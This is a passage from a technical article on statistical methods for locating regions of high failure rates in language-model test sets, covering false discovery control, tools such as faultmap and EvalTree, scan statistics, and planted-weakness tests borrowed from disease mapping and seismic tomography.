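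Small choices can change which topics are flagged. If the tester had tested only topics with at least 15 prompts, Swahili dialogue would have dropped out, the second limit at 5% would have risen to 0.0143, and the procedure would have flagged medical advice and laboratory safety. Such a minimum is legitimate because it depends only on the prompts, but the tester has to set it before seeing the results.

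The overall 10% failure rate is an imperfect reference because it includes each topic's own failures and is itself an estimate. Fisher's exact test avoids both problems by comparing each topic with the other seven. The p-values are 0.007 for medical advice, 0.012 for laboratory safety and 0.021 for tax law, so only the first two are flagged at a 5% false discovery rate.

The evidence that the topics differ at all is much stronger. The eight raw rates vary about four times as much as chance would produce, and the probability of that much variation arising by chance is well below 1%. It remains unclear which topics are responsible. The Australian Cancer Atlas, an online map of cancer rates in 2,148 small areas, reports a similar overall test for each cancer. In *Development of the Australian Cancer Atlas*, Duncan, Cramb and colleagues (2019) advise readers to be more cautious about individual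 areas when that overall evidence is weak.

### Testing clusters of prompts

*faultmap* applies the same kind of test to its clusters of prompts. By default, it finds the clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. It compares each cluster's failure rate with the baseline, using Fisher's exact test when an expected count is below five and a chi-squared test otherwise, and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. A language model names each flagged cluster and suggests a cause and a remedy. The suggested cause is a guess, since the test shows only that the failure rate is high.

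The documentation describes the tests as one-sided, but its chi-squared formula gives a two-sided probability. If the tool compares each topic with the other seven, the formula gives a probability of 0.008 for medical advice and 0.030 for tax law, and the tool would flag medical advice and laboratory safety. If the code halves the probability to make it one-sided, the tool would also flag tax law.

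The flags also depend on how the tool detects failures. When a tester supplies neither scores nor correct answers, *faultmap* samples eight more answers to each prompt from the model and gives inconsistent answers a low score. A model that always gives the same wrong dose would get a high score, so the tool wouldn't flag dose calculations.

The tool can also flag clusters where one model is worse than another, which is useful after an update. It counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models fails. In the documentation's example, model A succeeds where B fails on 18 legal prompts, and the reverse happens on one. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

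Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree tests regions of many sizes at once. It builds its tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again until every branch ends in a single question. At each division, it chooses the number of groups with the best silhouette score.
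4. A language model summarises the skills in each branch.

EvalTree then works down the tree from the top. It flags a branch only if accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ in that branch and in all its sufficiently large sub-branches. Otherwise, it moves down a level.

Suppose that τ is 90%, that a model fails 12 of 20 dose calculations and 6 of the 80 other medical advice prompts, and that both groups are large enough to test. Accuracy on medical advice as a whole is significantly below 90%, but accuracy on the 80 other prompts is 92.5%. EvalTree would therefore move down and flag only the dose calculations, where the p-value is below one in ten million. This is more useful to a developer than flagging the whole topic.

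Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches tested, but suggest choosing τ with that number in mind. A lower τ reduces false alarms, but the tester still can't tell what share of the flagged branches are false alarms.

They did check the flagged branches on new questions. They built the tree from one part of a benchmark and used its clusters to assign questions from the other part to branches. Accuracy on the new questions in flagged branches was generally below τ, and the result was similar with questions from a different benchmark. This is good evidence that the flags are right on average, although a few false alarms could be hidden among many real weaknesses.

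The team also compared EvalTree with two earlier methods that produce lists of weaknesses, TextDiff and QualEval. On MATH and on 10,000 real conversations with chatbots, models did worst on the weaknesses EvalTree identified. In simulated results with ten known weaknesses, EvalTree's lists matched the true ones better than the best list from either other method for most list lengths. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

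In another experiment, the team generated extra training questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with questions aimed at mathematics in general.

Even a well-supported flag can have a cause outside the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree flagged a branch about ethical and sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

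### Regions chosen by looking at failures

Clusters based only on prompt text don't depend on the model's answers, so a tester can use those answers to test whether failures concentrate in particular clusters. The same answers can't be used this way if the tester also used the failures to choose the regions. TextDiff, for example, gives a language model some failures and some successes and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. It then measures accuracy on the questions in the same data that match each description, and keeps the descriptions with the lowest accuracy. An ordinary test of those descriptions on that data would exaggerate the evidence, because the method has already searched the data for groups in which the model did badly.

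Suppose a model fails on 10% of all prompts, and a tester randomly divides 1,000 prompts into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group has five or more failures. A tester who picks out that group and tests it without accounting for the other 49 gets a p-value of 0.043 or less, even though the group's extra failures are due to chance.

Clustering only the failures can also mislead, because the largest cluster may just reflect where the most prompts are, as with the 32 coding failures. Some clustering methods return clusters even when the points are random, as Xie, Shekhar and Li (2021) point out in *Statistically-Robust Clustering Techniques for Mapping Spatial Hotspots*.

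Testers can also use the outcomes without meaning to. The final test is unreliable if they try several clusterings and keep the one with the most flagged regions, or adjust the minimum cluster size after seeing what gets flagged. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score is safe if the calculation uses only the text.

One remedy is to find regions with half of the data and test them with the other half, keeping variants of the same prompt in the same half. Testing on less data weakens the evidence. If half of the medical prompts went into the test and 9 of those 50 failed, the failure rate would still be 18%, but the p-value would rise from 0.010 to 0.058.

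The other remedy uses all the data. The tester repeats the entire search on simulated test results that contain no weak region, then compares what the search found in the real data with what it found in the simulated data.

### Scanning for the worst neighbourhood

The spatial scan statistic is the standard method of this kind. Kulldorff developed it for maps in 1997, and epidemiologists use it to look for disease clusters. On a failure map, it works as follows:

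1. List the candidate windows. A window could be a prompt together with its nearest neighbours, for every prompt and every size from 10 to 500. With 1,000 prompts, this gives 491,000 windows, many of them overlapping.
2. Calculate a score for each window, based on how much better two failure rates, one inside and one outside, explain the data than a single rate does.
3. Record the highest score.
4. Shuffle the outcomes among the prompts, leaving the prompts where they are, and find the highest score again. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
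5. Count the shuffles with a highest score at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

For outcomes of 0 and 1, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Let n of the N prompts lie in window R, and let p̂, q̂ and p̄ be the failure rates inside the window, outside it and overall. Then

T(R) = n[p̂ ln(p̂/p̄) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p̄))] + (N − n)[q̂ ln(q̂/p̄) + (1 − q̂) ln((1 − q̂)/(1 − p̄))]

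if p̂ is greater than q̂, and 0 otherwise.

If the eight topics are the only windows, the scores are 3.35 for medical advice, 3.09 for laboratory safety and 2.37 for tax law. The highest score in the shuffled data is at least 3.35 about 3% of the time, so this scan would flag medical advice at the 5% level. With 491,000 windows, the highest scores in the shuffled data would be much larger, and 3.35 would no longer be unusual. Shuffling therefore accounts for the number of windows searched, and also for their overlap, because each shuffle applies the same outcomes to every window.

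### Correlated failures and false alarms

Shuffling assumes that outcomes are independent and that, without a cluster, every prompt is equally likely to fail. Near-copies break the first assumption. Suppose again that the 15 laboratory prompts are five variants of each of three templates, but that the variants of each template always succeed or fail together. The five failures then amount to one failed template out of three. With a true failure rate of 10%, the chance of at least one failed template is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, far above the 1.3% for independent prompts.

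Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for Spatial Correlation in the Scan Statistic*, studied a related problem in disease maps, where neighbouring areas often have similar rates for unrecorded reasons. They simulated disease counts in New Mexico's counties with this background variation but no separate cluster. In the worst cases, the ordinary scan gave a p-value of 0.01 or less in about 80% of simulations, when it should have done so in 1%.

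To correct this, they compare the real data with maps simulated from a model with correlated variation. They fit the model to data that appear free of clusters and calculate the highest score on each simulated map. For brain cancer in New Mexico, the ordinary scan found a cluster of seven counties with a p-value of 0.009 when it ignored age, sex and race. With the new comparison, the p-value for 1983–1991 was 0.25. For chickenpox in France, the ordinary scan gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 109 of 117 four-week periods, while the new comparison did so in only 2.

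The correction was incomplete in the simulations, and false alarms remained too common. When Loh and Zhu used the true settings instead of estimates, the rate came close to the intended level, so the remaining error came mostly from estimating how far the correlation reached.

If the test prompts include near-copies made from templates, a tester can shuffle whole templates instead of single outcomes, provided that the templates have the same number of variants and each scan window contains all of a template's variants or none of them. Gradual variation in the failure rate is harder to deal with. If a model gets steadily worse as contracts get longer, the ordinary scan may flag the long contracts, while a scan that allows for correlated variation may not. The model does fail more often on long contracts, so the ordinary scan's result isn't really a false alarm. The correlated scan tests the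 narrower question of whether some area is worse than the usual variation across the map would explain.

### Small windows and large windows

An ordinary scan applies the same threshold to windows of all sizes, which makes broad weaknesses harder to find. A thousand prompts contain 100 separate windows of 10 prompts but only eight of 125. The small windows have many more chances to produce an extreme score, so they largely determine the threshold for large windows too.

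*Optimal and Fast Detection of Spatial Clusters with Scan Statistics* (Walther, 2010) groups the windows by size and gives each group its own threshold. With 1,000 prompts, the groups contain windows of about 63–125, 31–62, 16–31 and 8–15 prompts. Walther uses the same shuffles to set the thresholds so that the chance of even one false alarm across all groups stays below 5%.

In his example, each of 1,000 random points has a 40% chance of a positive label, except in a small box, where the chance is 75%, and a broad strip, where it is 60%. The ordinary scan found only the box, while the scan with separate thresholds found both. Walther reports that this happened often when he generated new data. He also proves that, in large samples, searching over many sizes detects clusters almost as well as knowing the right size in advance.

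The proof is for rectangular windows on a map whose coordinates are independent or nearly so, and an embedding's coordinates are unlikely to be. Separate thresholds can still be used with other kinds of windows, because shuffling can provide a threshold for any group of them.

### What the best window shows about an edge

As Walther explains, a significant result for a window establishes only that the failure rate is raised somewhere inside it. The rate may be normal in part of the window, and the region where it is raised may extend beyond it.

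A single outcome can also move the edge of the best window. In the example with 12 failures in 20 dose calculations, a window containing only those 20 prompts scores 15.6. Suppose the next three prompts outward are two successes and then a failure. A window that includes all three scores 15.9, so the scan would choose it, even though one failure in three prompts is unremarkable when the background rate is about 10%. If the third prompt had also been a success, the window would stop at 20.

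Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026), in *Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence*, treat finding a patch's edge as a separate problem from testing whether a weak patch exists, and note that most earlier work covers only the test. Their method locates rectangular patches on a regular grid even when the noise is correlated. It would need adapting for prompts in an embedding, which don't lie on a grid. They also mention work that replaces the hard boundary with a fuzzy one by measuring, for each location, how strongly the best few candidate clusters support including it. A tester can do something similar by listing all windows with scores close to the highest and showing how many of them contain each prompt.

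### The chance that a rate is too high

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if a region were no worse than average. Testers often want to know how likely it is that the region's failure rate is above a level that matters. In a Bayesian model, this is the share of the posterior distribution above that level, called the exceedance probability. If software draws random samples from the posterior, the tester can estimate this probability as the fraction of samples above the level.

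The table uses beta-binomial shrinkage with a mean of 10% and m = 20. The last column gives the chance that a topic and every topic above it all have failure rates above 10%.

| Topic | Estimated rate | Chance above 15% | Chance above 10% | Joint chance above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 16.7% | 67% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Tax law | 17.1% | 66% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Laboratory safety | 20.0% | 76% | 95.2% | 90.1% |
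| Mathematics | 10.0% | 1% | 48% | 43% |
| Swahili dialogue | 6.7% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Foreign-language contracts | 6.7% | 3% | 17% | 1% |
| Coding | 8.1% | <1% | 8% | <1% |
| Summarising | 6.5% | <1% | 4% | <1% |

Medical advice is the topic most likely to have a failure rate above 10%, but laboratory safety is the most likely to have one above 15%. Because the ranking depends on the threshold, the tester should choose the threshold beforehand, based on what failure rate would be unacceptable in use.

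If the tester flags the first three topics, the average chance that a flagged topic has a true rate below 10% is 3.4%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged nothing at 5% because it starts from a different assumption. It is designed to guard against the possibility that every topic has a true rate of 10%, whereas the posterior assumes that topics differ and that 42% of them have rates above 10%. With m = 100, which assumes that the topics are more alike, the chance of being above 10% falls to 96% for medical advice, 89% for tax law and 83% for laboratory safety.

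### Regions that could be failing

A region is very probably failing if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold. If only the upper end is above it, the region could be failing, but the data are inconclusive. A developer deciding what to repair will mostly care about the first group. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use also needs the second, because it includes regions with too few prompts to rule out a serious weakness.

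With a threshold of 15%, only laboratory safety has a raw Wilson interval entirely above the threshold, starting at 15.2%. Medical advice, tax law, contracts and Swahili dialogue could be failing, since their intervals include 15%. The intervals for coding, mathematics and summarising are entirely below it. These raw intervals treat each topic separately. After shrinkage, which also uses data from the other topics, the probability that laboratory safety's failure rate is above 15% is only 76%.

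These are pointwise statements, meaning that each concerns one region at a time. A tester who makes many of them should expect some to be wrong. Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, separate three sets that readers of a map can easily confuse. Here they are for the eight topics, with a threshold of 10% and 95% confidence:

| Set | Topics in it |
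|---|---|
| Each topic has a 95% chance of being above 10% | medical advice, tax law, laboratory safety |
| There is a 95% chance that all topics in the set are above 10% | medical advice |
| There is a 95% chance that the set includes every topic above 10% | all except summarising |

With 1,000 prompts, the tester can identify one topic where the failure rate is almost certainly above 10% and can clear only one other, which leaves six undecided.

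For the joint set, Bolin and Lindgren add locations one at a time, usually starting with the highest exceedance probability, and recalculate the chance that all of them are above the threshold. They stop just before that chance falls below 95%. For the separate topics in the table, it is the product of the topics' individual probabilities. On a smoothed map, neighbouring estimates tend to be too high or too low together, so multiplying would give the wrong answer. The tester can instead calculate the share of posterior samples in which every location in the set is above the threshold.

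The joint column can also serve as a map layer. A reader who wants 90% confidence that the statement holds for all the included topics together can include every topic with a value of at least 90%. Bolin and Lindgren (2016), in *Calculating Probabilistic Excursion Sets and Related Quantities Using excursions*, describe free software for these calculations that handles Gaussian processes and the usual disease-mapping models.

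### Drawing the uncertainty

The Australian Cancer Atlas shows one way to put this information on a map. Yellow marks the national average, red marks higher rates and blue marks lower ones. A second layer then fades uncertain areas towards the yellow of the average. If P is the probability that an area is above average, Duncan and colleagues define the confidence that it differs from average as

2 × |P − 0.5|.

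An area with P = 50% has a confidence of zero and fades completely, while one with P near 0% or 100% keeps its full colour. The Australian Cancer Atlas treats an area as genuinely different from average when its confidence is above 60%, which means P is above 80% or below 20%. This cut-off comes from Richardson and colleagues (2004).

On a failure map, that cut-off would be too low for sparse regions. There is a 19.9% chance that Swahili dialogue's failure rate is above 10%, so its confidence is 60.2%, and the map would mark it as better than average after only ten prompts.

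Fading towards the average colour could also make an untested topic look like mathematics, as with a Gaussian process far from any prompts. Under the same assumptions, the untested topic would have a confidence of 16% and mathematics has 4%, so both would appear pale yellow. Fading keeps readers of a cancer atlas from mistaking noise for a real difference, but on a failure map it would be better to fade towards grey or use hatching. Goodwin, Saunders and colleagues (2024) report in *Designing the Australian Cancer Atlas* that the designers considered grey, but they already used it for areas with no estimate and areas a user had filtered out.

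The Atlas also has two more detailed graphs. The wave plot shows the range of plausible values for one area, with 60% and 80% intervals. The V-plot shows every area as a point, with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its confidence on the vertical axis. On a V-plot of the invented test set, laboratory safety would be furthest to the right, at 20.0%, but medical advice would be higher, with 97% confidence compared with 90% for laboratory safety.

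The designers consulted several groups of users over 21 months. Health practitioners and policy makers considered seeing the uncertainty essential, while members of the general public thought it was probably useful but said they wouldn't look at it. The designers therefore kept the fading on by default and hid the wave plot until a user asks for it. Goodwin and colleagues relied on workshops and focus groups, so their study shows what users preferred but doesn't measure whether the fading improved their decisions.

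## Testing how small a weakness the map can locate

At a 5% false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged none of the eight topics in the invented test set. Either the model has no weak topics or the test set is too small to reveal them. A planted-region test can help distinguish these two cases. Using the real prompts' locations, the tester simulates results from a model with a known weakness and checks whether the map finds that weakness. This requires no answers from the real model, so the tester can do it before any other testing.

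### Planting a known weakness

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Keep every test prompt where it is, along with any grouping by template.
2. Choose a region, such as a prompt and its 50 nearest neighbours, and give it a raised failure rate, such as 20%. Give all other prompts a background rate, such as 10%.
3. Draw a success or failure for each prompt at random from its rate.
4. Run the whole method on the simulated results, including the choice of smoothing and the decision rule.
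5. Record whether the method flagged the region, how far the flagged area's centre was from the true one, how much of the region it covered, how much it wrongly included, and what failure rate the map gave.
6. Repeat this several hundred times, then try other places, sizes and rates.
7. Run the simulation with no planted region and count how often the method flags something anyway.

If variants of a template tend to fail together, the simulation should reproduce that correlation. Otherwise, the test will overstate how precisely the map can locate weaknesses. Repeating the simulation more times gives a more precise estimate of how often the method finds a region. If it finds the region half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 repeats and 1.6 with 1,000.

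For a simple rule, the tester can calculate the results exactly instead of simulating them. Suppose the tester compares each of the eight topics with a known background rate of 10% and flags a topic if its one-sided p-value is at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The estimates in the table use shrinkage towards 10% with m = 20.

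| Topic | Prompts | Failures needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a 20% rate | Average estimate of a 20% rate | Rate with an 80% chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 57 | >99% | 19.5% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 250 | 38 | 98% | 19.3% | 17% |
| Summarising | 150 | 26 | 82% | 18.8% | 20% |
| Medical advice | 100 | 19 | 64% | 18.3% | 22% |
| Tax law | 50 | 12 | 29% | 17.1% | 28% |
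| Foreign-language contracts | 25 | 8 | 11% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Laboratory safety | 15 | 6 | 6% | 14.3% | 48% |
| Swahili dialogue | 10 | 5 | 3% | 13.3% | 58% |

If the model failed on a fifth of all possible Swahili prompts, twice the background rate, this rule would miss the weakness 97% of the time. The failure rate would have to reach 58% for the rule to have an 80% chance of flagging Swahili. With no planted weakness, the rule flags at least one topic in 2.8% of tests. That is below the intended 5% because failures come in whole numbers, so the tester could loosen the rule slightly. In the actual results, medical advice and laboratory safety are each one failure short of a flag.

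### Weaknesses that don't match the map's regions

The table assumes that each weakness fills a whole topic, which is the easiest case for a map divided by topic. Suppose instead that 20 prompts within a topic have a failure rate of 30% and all other prompts have a rate of 10%. If the 20 prompts are in tax law, the rule flags the topic 17% of the time. If they are in coding, it flags the topic less than 3% of the time, even though coding has the best resolution in the table, because 380 ordinary coding prompts dilute the excess failures. If the 20 prompts had their own region, the same rule would flag that region 39% of the time.

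Smoothing also changes a weakness's shape on the map. In the earlier example with a weak stretch of width 0.1, a window of width 0.2 halves the excess and doubles its apparent width, measured at half its height.

Uneven coverage can also shift where a weakness appears on the map. If the weak stretch is centred on a boundary between areas with 300 and 20 prompts per 0.1 of width, its dense half contains 150 prompts and its sparse half 10. The average position of its prompts is then 0.022 from the true centre, almost halfway to the edge. A method that locates a weakness by averaging the positions of its failures would make the same error.

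The tester can repeat the test across the task space to map the smallest region with a given failure rate that the method finds at least 80% of the time at each place. This resolution map should accompany the failure map, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an unflagged area is sound or just hard to assess.

### How many prompts a weakness needs

A short formula gives a first estimate of the sample size. To distinguish a rate p₁ from a background rate p₀, the tester needs about

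n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

prompts. Here z_α sets the chance of a false alarm and z_β the chance of finding a real weakness, called the power. The first term in the numerator keeps the threshold for a flag far enough above p₀, and the second keeps it far enough below p₁. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. If the tester examines 100 regions and applies the Bonferroni correction, the false-alarm limit for each is 0.05% and z_α rises to 3.29.

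| True rate, with a 10% background | Prompts if testing one region | Prompts in each region if testing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 252 | 663 |
| 20% | 69 | 175 |
| 30% | 19 | 47 |

Testing 100 regions instead of one multiplies the number of prompts needed in each by only about 2.5. The size of the weakness matters more, since halving the excess failure rate from 10 points to 5 nearly quadruples the number. The formula is approximate, especially for small samples. With 69 prompts, an exact test flags a region that has 12 or more failures, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0% and a power of 75%.

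These are effective numbers of prompts, so with a design effect of 3, as in the earlier template example, the tester needs about 207 prompts instead of 69.

Errors by the judge increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures at random. A true failure rate of 10% then appears as 18%, and a true rate of 20% appears as 26%. Because the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 and the outcomes become more variable, one region needs about 157 prompts instead of 69.

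### The checkerboard test in seismology

Seismologists have used planted patterns in tests for decades. In seismic tomography, they use the travel times of earthquake waves to work out how fast the waves move through each part of the Earth. Many wave paths cross some parts and few cross others, much as test prompts cover a task space unevenly. In *On the use of sensitivity tests in seismic tomography*, Rawlinson and Spakman (2016) trace these tests to the 1980s, when seismologists needed a way to check models too large for their resolution to be calculated directly.

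The usual pattern is a checkerboard of alternating fast and slow blocks. The seismologist calculates the travel times that this imaginary Earth would produce along the real wave paths. They then feed those times into the mapping method and check where the resulting map reproduces the checkerboard. *Crustal structure of the northern Dinarides*, for example, blanks out the poorly resolved areas in its checkerboard figure.

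For methods that combine the data linearly, the result follows a simple equation:

estimated map = R × true map + effect of noise.

Each row of the resolution matrix R lists how much every part of the true map contributes to one estimate. If R has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, there is no blurring. Planting a spike, a single raised point with nothing around it, reveals one column of R, which shows how that point spreads across the map.

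The same equation applies to the expected value of a kernel average with a fixed bandwidth. In the earlier example, where tax and contract prompts are one bandwidth apart, true failure rates of 20% for tax law and 10% for contracts would appear on the map as 17.7% and 15.5% on average. More than half of the 10-point excess in tax law also appears in contracts, which have no excess of their own.

The tester can find this blurring without simulating anything, by kernel-averaging the planted rates instead of zeros and ones. Rawlinson and Spakman similarly recommend tests without noise to study blurring, and separate tests for the effect of noise. This shortcut requires a linear method, and many methods for failure maps aren't linear. If the bandwidth depends on the outcomes, or the method scans for the worst window, the tester has to simulate complete results.

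### Why one recovered pattern isn't enough

A checkerboard test can hide the blurring it is meant to reveal. In a simulated example, Rawlinson and Spakman planted closely spaced blocks and then widely spaced spikes of the same size. In the area with the best coverage, the checkerboard came back with little visible distortion, but the spikes had smeared towards the edges of the map. Where coverage was poor, some spikes came back five or six times as long as they were wide. In the checkerboard, neighbouring blocks with opposite signs had masked this smearing. It is therefore better to test a failure map by planting one weak region at a time, or a few that are far apart.

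A successful test with small regions doesn't guarantee that the method can find larger ones. Rawlinson and Spakman describe a 1993 demonstration in which Lévêque, Rivera and Wittlinger used the same wave paths to recover a fine checkerboard perfectly but almost none of a coarse one. Large features are usually easier to recover, though, as they were in Rawlinson and Spakman's own example.

Similarly, when a failure map compares each region with the overall failure rate, a broader weakness can be harder to flag because it raises the overall rate. If the failure rate is 20% in coding and 10% in the other topics, the overall rate is 14%, and coding is about 3.5 standard errors above it. If mathematics also has a rate of 20%, the overall rate rises to 16.5%, and coding is only 1.9 standard errors above it.

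Rawlinson and Spakman conclude that these tests can expose a lack of resolution, but that good recovery of one pattern is little evidence of good resolution. They recommend planting features of several sizes. An approach they credit to Zelt also varies the position and orientation of the pattern, and uses the size of the smallest well-recovered block at each place as the resolution there.

In *Global assessment of tomographic resolution and uncertainty*, Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) increase the target size of the features step by step and map resolution alongside uncertainty. Together, the two maps show where and at what scale a seismologist can interpret the estimated values. A failure map with many well-spread prompts but a very wide smoothing window would also need both resolution and uncertainty maps, because its estimates could be precise and still miss every small weakness.

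### Simulations that flatter the method

A planted pattern can also be too easy to recover because it matches the method's assumptions. When Rawlinson and Spakman used a map recovered from data as the pattern for a new test, the test recovered it almost unchanged. The method had already removed the features it couldn't resolve, so the test couldn't reveal that they were missing. A tester who plants the hills already visible on a failure map has the same problem. If smoothing has turned a narrow peak into a broad hill, recovering the hill doesn't show that the method could have recovered the peak.

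A more useful test removes a feature from the map. Seismologists can delete part of a sinking slab of rock, simulate the data the edited map would produce, and see whether the missing part reappears when they rebuild the map from those data. If it does, the method may have produced that part of the original map by smearing the rest of the slab. A tester can similarly set a suspicious region to the background failure rate, leave its neighbours unchanged, and check whether the region still looks weak in a map rebuilt from simulated results.

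Recovery was also worse when Rawlinson and Spakman planted features with sharper edges than their map's building blocks could represent, so a test that plants only features the blocks can represent is unfairly easy. Simulating failure rates from a Gaussian process and then recovering them with the same Gaussian process and length scale would give a failure map an equally unfair advantage. Planting a weakness as a compact ball in the embedding that the map uses also makes the test easier, because it guarantees that neighbouring prompts fail at similar rates.

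It is better to define some of the planted weaknesses by an attribute of the prompt, regardless of where the embedding places the prompts that have it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts ask for a table, and the model fails on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. If the embedding spreads the 50 evenly, every neighbourhood of 20 prompts contains one of them and has an expected failure rate of 12.5%. The map then looks the same everywhere, although the model fails on most requests for tables. Changing the window would not fix this, because the embedding has separated the prompts that fail for the same reason.

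### Planted cancer clusters in Yorkshire

The Yorkshire simulations mentioned earlier, by Richardson and colleagues (2004), are probably the fullest planted-region study of disease maps. The researchers based the expected number of cases in each of 532 wards on prostate cancer among men aged 45 to 64, then planted raised risks in three patterns:

- five isolated wards, with between 0.8 and 7.4 expected cases each
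- one group of four adjoining wards, with an average of 5.4 expected cases each
- 20 separate groups, each with about 1% of all expected cases.

They tried risks of 1.5, 2 and 3 times the background, and multiplied the expected number of cases by 1, 2, 4 or 10. They simulated each of the 36 scenarios 100 times.

They smoothed each simulated map with three models: the Besag-York-Mollié model, a version of it that penalises absolute instead of squared differences between neighbours, and a mixture model. The mixture model sorts wards into a few risk classes and favours putting neighbours in the same class. For the first two models, they flagged a ward if the probability that its risk was above average exceeded 80%.

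The table shows results from the Besag-York-Mollié model for the group of four wards. Each cell gives the share of raised wards that the model detected, followed by the average estimated risk relative to the background.

| Expected cases per ward | True risk 1.5 | True risk 2 | True risk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18%, 1.04 | 42%, 1.08 | 95%, 1.45 |
| 11 | 30%, 1.04 | 74%, 1.14 | 100%, 1.76 |
| 22 | 53%, 1.05 | 97%, 1.23 | 100%, 2.11 |
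| 54 | 90%, 1.09 | 100%, 1.45 | 100%, 2.43 |

With about 20 expected cases per ward, the model detected a 1.5-fold risk about half the time, but its average estimate of that risk was only 1.05. It detected a doubled risk 97% of the time, with an average estimate of 1.23. A reader who looked only at the estimated risks would probably have dismissed both. The probability that a risk is above average is a much better way to find a weakness, because it can stay high even when smoothing removes most of the excess from the estimate.

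A raised risk confined to one ward was harder to detect because smoothing pulls the ward's estimate toward those of its neighbours, which are all normal. In a ward with 21 expected cases, the model detected a 1.5-fold risk 22% of the time and a doubled risk 76% of the time. A separate test of that ward, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the doubled risk more than 95% of the time.

If a failure map had a 10% background rate and 200 prompts per region, each region would have 20 expected failures. A similar effect would then make a true failure rate of 15% across a group of four regions appear as about 10.5%, and a true rate of 20% appear as about 12.3%. The comparison is rough because cancer, unlike model failure, is rare, but it suggests that a heavily smoothed map can hide a doubled failure rate even with 800 prompts in the weak area.

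Richardson and colleagues consider their rule specific, meaning it rarely flags normal wards. With the Besag-York-Mollié model, it flagged at most 10% of them in any scenario. But when almost all wards are normal, even a low rate produces many false alarms. In the scenario with 22 expected cases and a 1.5-fold risk in four wards, the rule flagged 5% of the other 528 wards, or about 26 false alarms for every two wards with raised risk that it detected. A tester should therefore report the number of false alarms on a whole map as well as their rate.

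Penalising absolute differences had little effect on the results. With 22 expected cases per ward, the mixture model estimated a doubled risk at 1.72 on average, compared with 1.23 for the Besag-York-Mollié model. But when the evidence was weak, the mixture model tended to put wards with raised risk in the background class, and it detected only 5% of wards with a 1.5-fold risk.

The mixture model also needed a different decision rule. Richardson and colleagues chose their original rule using the two simpler patterns. It flagged a ward if the probability that its risk exceeded 1.5 was above 5%, and its false-alarm rate in those patterns was at most 11%. With 20 groups, the same rule flagged up to 52% of the normal wards, and they had to raise the probability cut-off from 5% to 40% to bring false alarms down to 7% or less. A tester who sets a threshold using one planted region should therefore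 check it on maps with several planted regions.

### Planted errors in image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have run similar tests on methods that search for groups of inputs with high error rates. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They defined each weak group by a label that the search method couldn't see, so the group didn't have to be compact in the method's embedding. They created the weaknesses in three ways:

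- making a kind of example rare, at 1% to 10% of its class
- linking the correct answer to an irrelevant feature, as with chest drains and collapsed lungs
- giving a kind of example wrong labels 1% to 30% of the time.

Some cases used a real model trained on the altered data and were kept if its accuracy was lower on the chosen group by a set margin. Others used simulated predictions, with the remaining errors scattered at random. Trained models are more realistic, but they may have other weaknesses that nobody planted, and a search method gets no credit for finding those. Simulated predictions largely avoid this problem.

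The main measure was precision at 10, the share of the ten examples most strongly assigned to a discovered group that belong to the planted group. With trained models on photographs, using a general-purpose image embedding instead of the tested model's own internal representation raised average precision by nearly 15 points. The model's own representation was more competitive for weaknesses caused by an irrelevant feature, probably because the model had learned to represent that feature.

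Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, used the same collection of tests for a method that looks for errors linked to one another. They connect each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 to maximise

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ.

lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, a measure of how wrong it was, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours examples with large errors, the second favours groups with many nearest-neighbour links, and λ sets the balance between the two. The weights can add up to at most a chosen share of the data. The examples with the largest weights form the discovered group.

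The table gives precision at 10 for this method and three earlier ones, including Domino (Eyuboglu et al.) and Spotlight (d'Eon et al.).

| Method | Irrelevant feature | Rare examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The newest method did best on all three kinds of weakness, but about half of its top ten examples were still wrong when the weakness came from an irrelevant feature. Yu and colleagues also report that its groups are the most compact by their own measure. This is weaker evidence than the precision scores, which use the planted groups, because the method directly maximises the compactness measure.

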